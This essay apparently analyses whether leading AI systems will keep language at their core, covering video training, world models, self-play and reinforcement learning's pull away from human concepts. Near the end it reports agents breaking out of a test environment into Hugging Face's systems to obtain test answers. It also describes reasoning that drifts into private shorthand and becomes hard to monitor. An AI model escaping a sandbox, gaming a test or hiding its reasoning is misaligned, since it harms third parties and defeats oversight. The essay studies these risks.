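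Adding all this video to the indexed web would make the supply of data about 3.6 times as large. If training sets doubled in size every year, that would postpone the limit by less than two years (log₂ 3.6 ≈ 1.85), ignoring new uploads. The recent fall in OpenAI's loss also doesn't suggest that a shortage of text is already slowing pretraining, though better training methods could be hiding any such effect.

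David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a different reason in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know, so future agents should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect that agents could discover better ones. If they're right, a shift towards experience could change how a system reasons as well as what it knows.

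Several companies are building world models, which predict how a scene will change, often in response to actions. Fei-Fei Li co-founded World Labs to work on them, and Yann LeCun, who worked on V-JEPA 2, left Meta to start a company with a similar aim. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that simulates an interactive world in real time, with sound and natural human motion. But Gemini models steer it, so even this world model still depends on language.

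### Why text will probably keep a central place

Text holds a lot of useful information in few tokens because its writers have already picked out what matters. The sentence "The bridge closed because its steel had rusted" takes perhaps a dozen tokens. A minute of footage of the bridge, at one frame a second and 576 tokens per frame, takes about 35,000, and it might not show why the bridge closed. The footage contains many details that the sentence leaves out, such as the bridge's exact shape, but fewer tasks depend on them.

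Pretraining on text also makes reinforcement learning practical, because a system can learn from rewards only if it sometimes earns one. A system without useful knowledge that has a one-in-a-million chance of completing a task will fail all of its first 1,000 attempts 99.9% of the time. AlphaZero avoided this problem because nearly every game of Go has a winner, but a half-finished computer program or scientific study often earns nothing. According to Raschka, pretraining usually gives a model knowledge, and later training lets it use that knowledge.

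Finally, people want to give these systems instructions and read their answers, so a developer who started with a text-free predictor would have to add language later and deal with all the difficulties of a language interface.

### Adding raw video to a language model

Developers can train a model on both video and text. Hwang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B on 64.4 billion visual tokens of uncaptioned video. They then trained this model and a copy without the video training on the same pictures with questions and answers, and compared the two.

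| Average score | Without video training | With video training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten image tests | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Four video tests | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Fourteen text tests | 48.0 | 48.9 |

The largest image gains were on charts (8.2 points) and documents (6.4 points). The small difference on text tests is probably not a real gain, because repeating the question-and-answer stage from the same starting point could change one reasoning score by 11.7 points. Both models also did worse on text than the original Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged 51.4. This was mainly because the question-and-answer stage had harmed their mathematics and reasoning. The video training doesn't seem to have caused any further loss.

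Nearly all the benefit appeared in the first 30% of the video training. After that, the average image and video scores changed by less than half a point, so a developer can't assume that 100 times as much video would help much more. Hwang and colleagues haven't tried shuffling the frames, so it is unclear whether the model learned from how events unfold or just from seeing more pictures.

This experiment provides little evidence about what a system would learn without human text, because the vision encoder had already learned from captions and the language model from a far larger amount of text. Hwang and colleagues also describe a study in which Tong and colleagues trained a network from scratch on a mixture of text and raw video. It predicted text about as well as a text-only network did, slightly better on familiar kinds of web text and worse on an unfamiliar collection. Both studies suggest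 that developers can add video without making language performance much worse, which removes one reason to choose between video and text.

### Three possible futures

One possibility is that leading systems will keep language at their core while learning from more video, sound and sensor data. This seems the most likely outcome over the next few years, since laboratories already build systems this way and their models are still getting better at predicting text and code. Many robot models also start from a language model.

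A system trained on both text and video could get most of its training tokens from video and still have strong pressure to represent human concepts. Suppose a developer combines 10 trillion tokens of text with ten million hours of video, at 2.1 million tokens an hour. Video would then supply about two-thirds of the tokens, but the network would still have to predict as much human writing as it would without the video. Whether the same network has to predict text therefore matters more for its concepts than what share of the data is text. Even if it does predict text, the network could keep some of what it learns from video in a form that its language abilities don't use, as happened with relative speed in V-JEPA-LM.

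Language models might instead use separate predictors as tools. An assistant could ask a weather model for a forecast, or test a robot's plan in a simulator like Genie 4. It could then explain the result in familiar words without knowing how the predictor had reached it, which would leave its users in much the same position as the SmartVault's owners. Such specialised predictors already exist, so their concepts could matter a great deal even if every leading assistant is a language model.

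Early experiments explore the remaining possibility, that the leading systems themselves learn without text. Levine (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained two networks that started with no data. One wrote short programs, which a simulated general-purpose computer ran to produce sequences of bytes, and the other learned to predict those sequences. Training rewarded the program writer for sequences that the learner could only just learn to predict. With more computing power, the learner also got predictably better at predicting natural data that it had never trained on.

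Some of the programs produced recognisable mathematical sequences, which fits the view that very different learners can arrive at the same ideas. But Levine presents the method as a proof of concept, and predicting natural data better than before falls far short of matching a system trained on that data. A developer using this method would also have little reason to exclude text permanently, since adding it later would make the system more useful.

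### Reinforcement learning and human concepts

A system with language at its core could still move away from human concepts during reinforcement learning, because the reward usually depends on whether it completes a task, and not on whether it writes as people do. Some developers limit this by adding a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. Training then maximises

E[r(y)] − β D(π‖π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for an output y, π₀ and π give the model's probabilities for outputs before and after training, D measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution gives each output a probability proportional to

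π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose a model initially solves a problem in plain English 99% of the time and in a private shorthand 1% of the time. If both get the same reward, those proportions don't change. If the shorthand gets 0.1 more, perhaps because it is quicker, its share depends on the strength of the penalty, β. With β = 0.1, its share rises to about 3%. With β = 0.02, it rises to 60%. When the penalty is weak, a small advantage in reward can therefore outweigh a strong initial tendency to use ordinary language, and some developers use no penalty.

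What models write provides some evidence of this. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, mixed languages in its reasoning and was often hard to read. For a later model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

Willison (2026) quotes a more recent example from the developer Theo Browne, who told GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video game. After two hours, it stopped with a question about which of two cryptically named files a component called "r24's reviewer" should write to. Browne couldn't have known what this meant. However, the model may only have failed to explain labels it had made up for ordinary files, and nobody has shown that reinforcement learning was the cause.

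OpenAI's staff rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it alarming that GPT-6 Astra is difficult to monitor, but also mentions leaked changes to the model's architecture, which are another possible cause of the difficulty.

Pachocki has raised a related worry about values. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, he wrote in September 2026 that good behaviour learned from rewards can fail in situations that training didn't cover, and that values learned in pretraining can shift under heavy optimisation. In one incident, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test, but still followed a rule against manipulating people. They may have learned a much narrower rule than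 their developers intended, much as KataGo learned a version of "safe from capture" that failed on large rings. But the agents may have understood that people would object, in which case the problem was their values rather than their concepts. Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models don't always get worse in this respect.

A model's unusual writing is weak evidence about its concepts. It could use strange abbreviations for familiar ideas, or write clear English while calculating with distinctions nobody has named. Much reinforcement learning also takes place in settings people designed, such as programming languages and mathematics problems, which should help keep human concepts useful.

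Researchers could measure the change more directly by fitting probes for a range of concepts before reinforcement learning and testing them at several points during it. If an old probe stopped working but a new one needed no more labelled examples than the old one had, the concept's representation would have changed without becoming harder to read. If the new probe needed many more examples, the concept's translation into human terms would have become longer.
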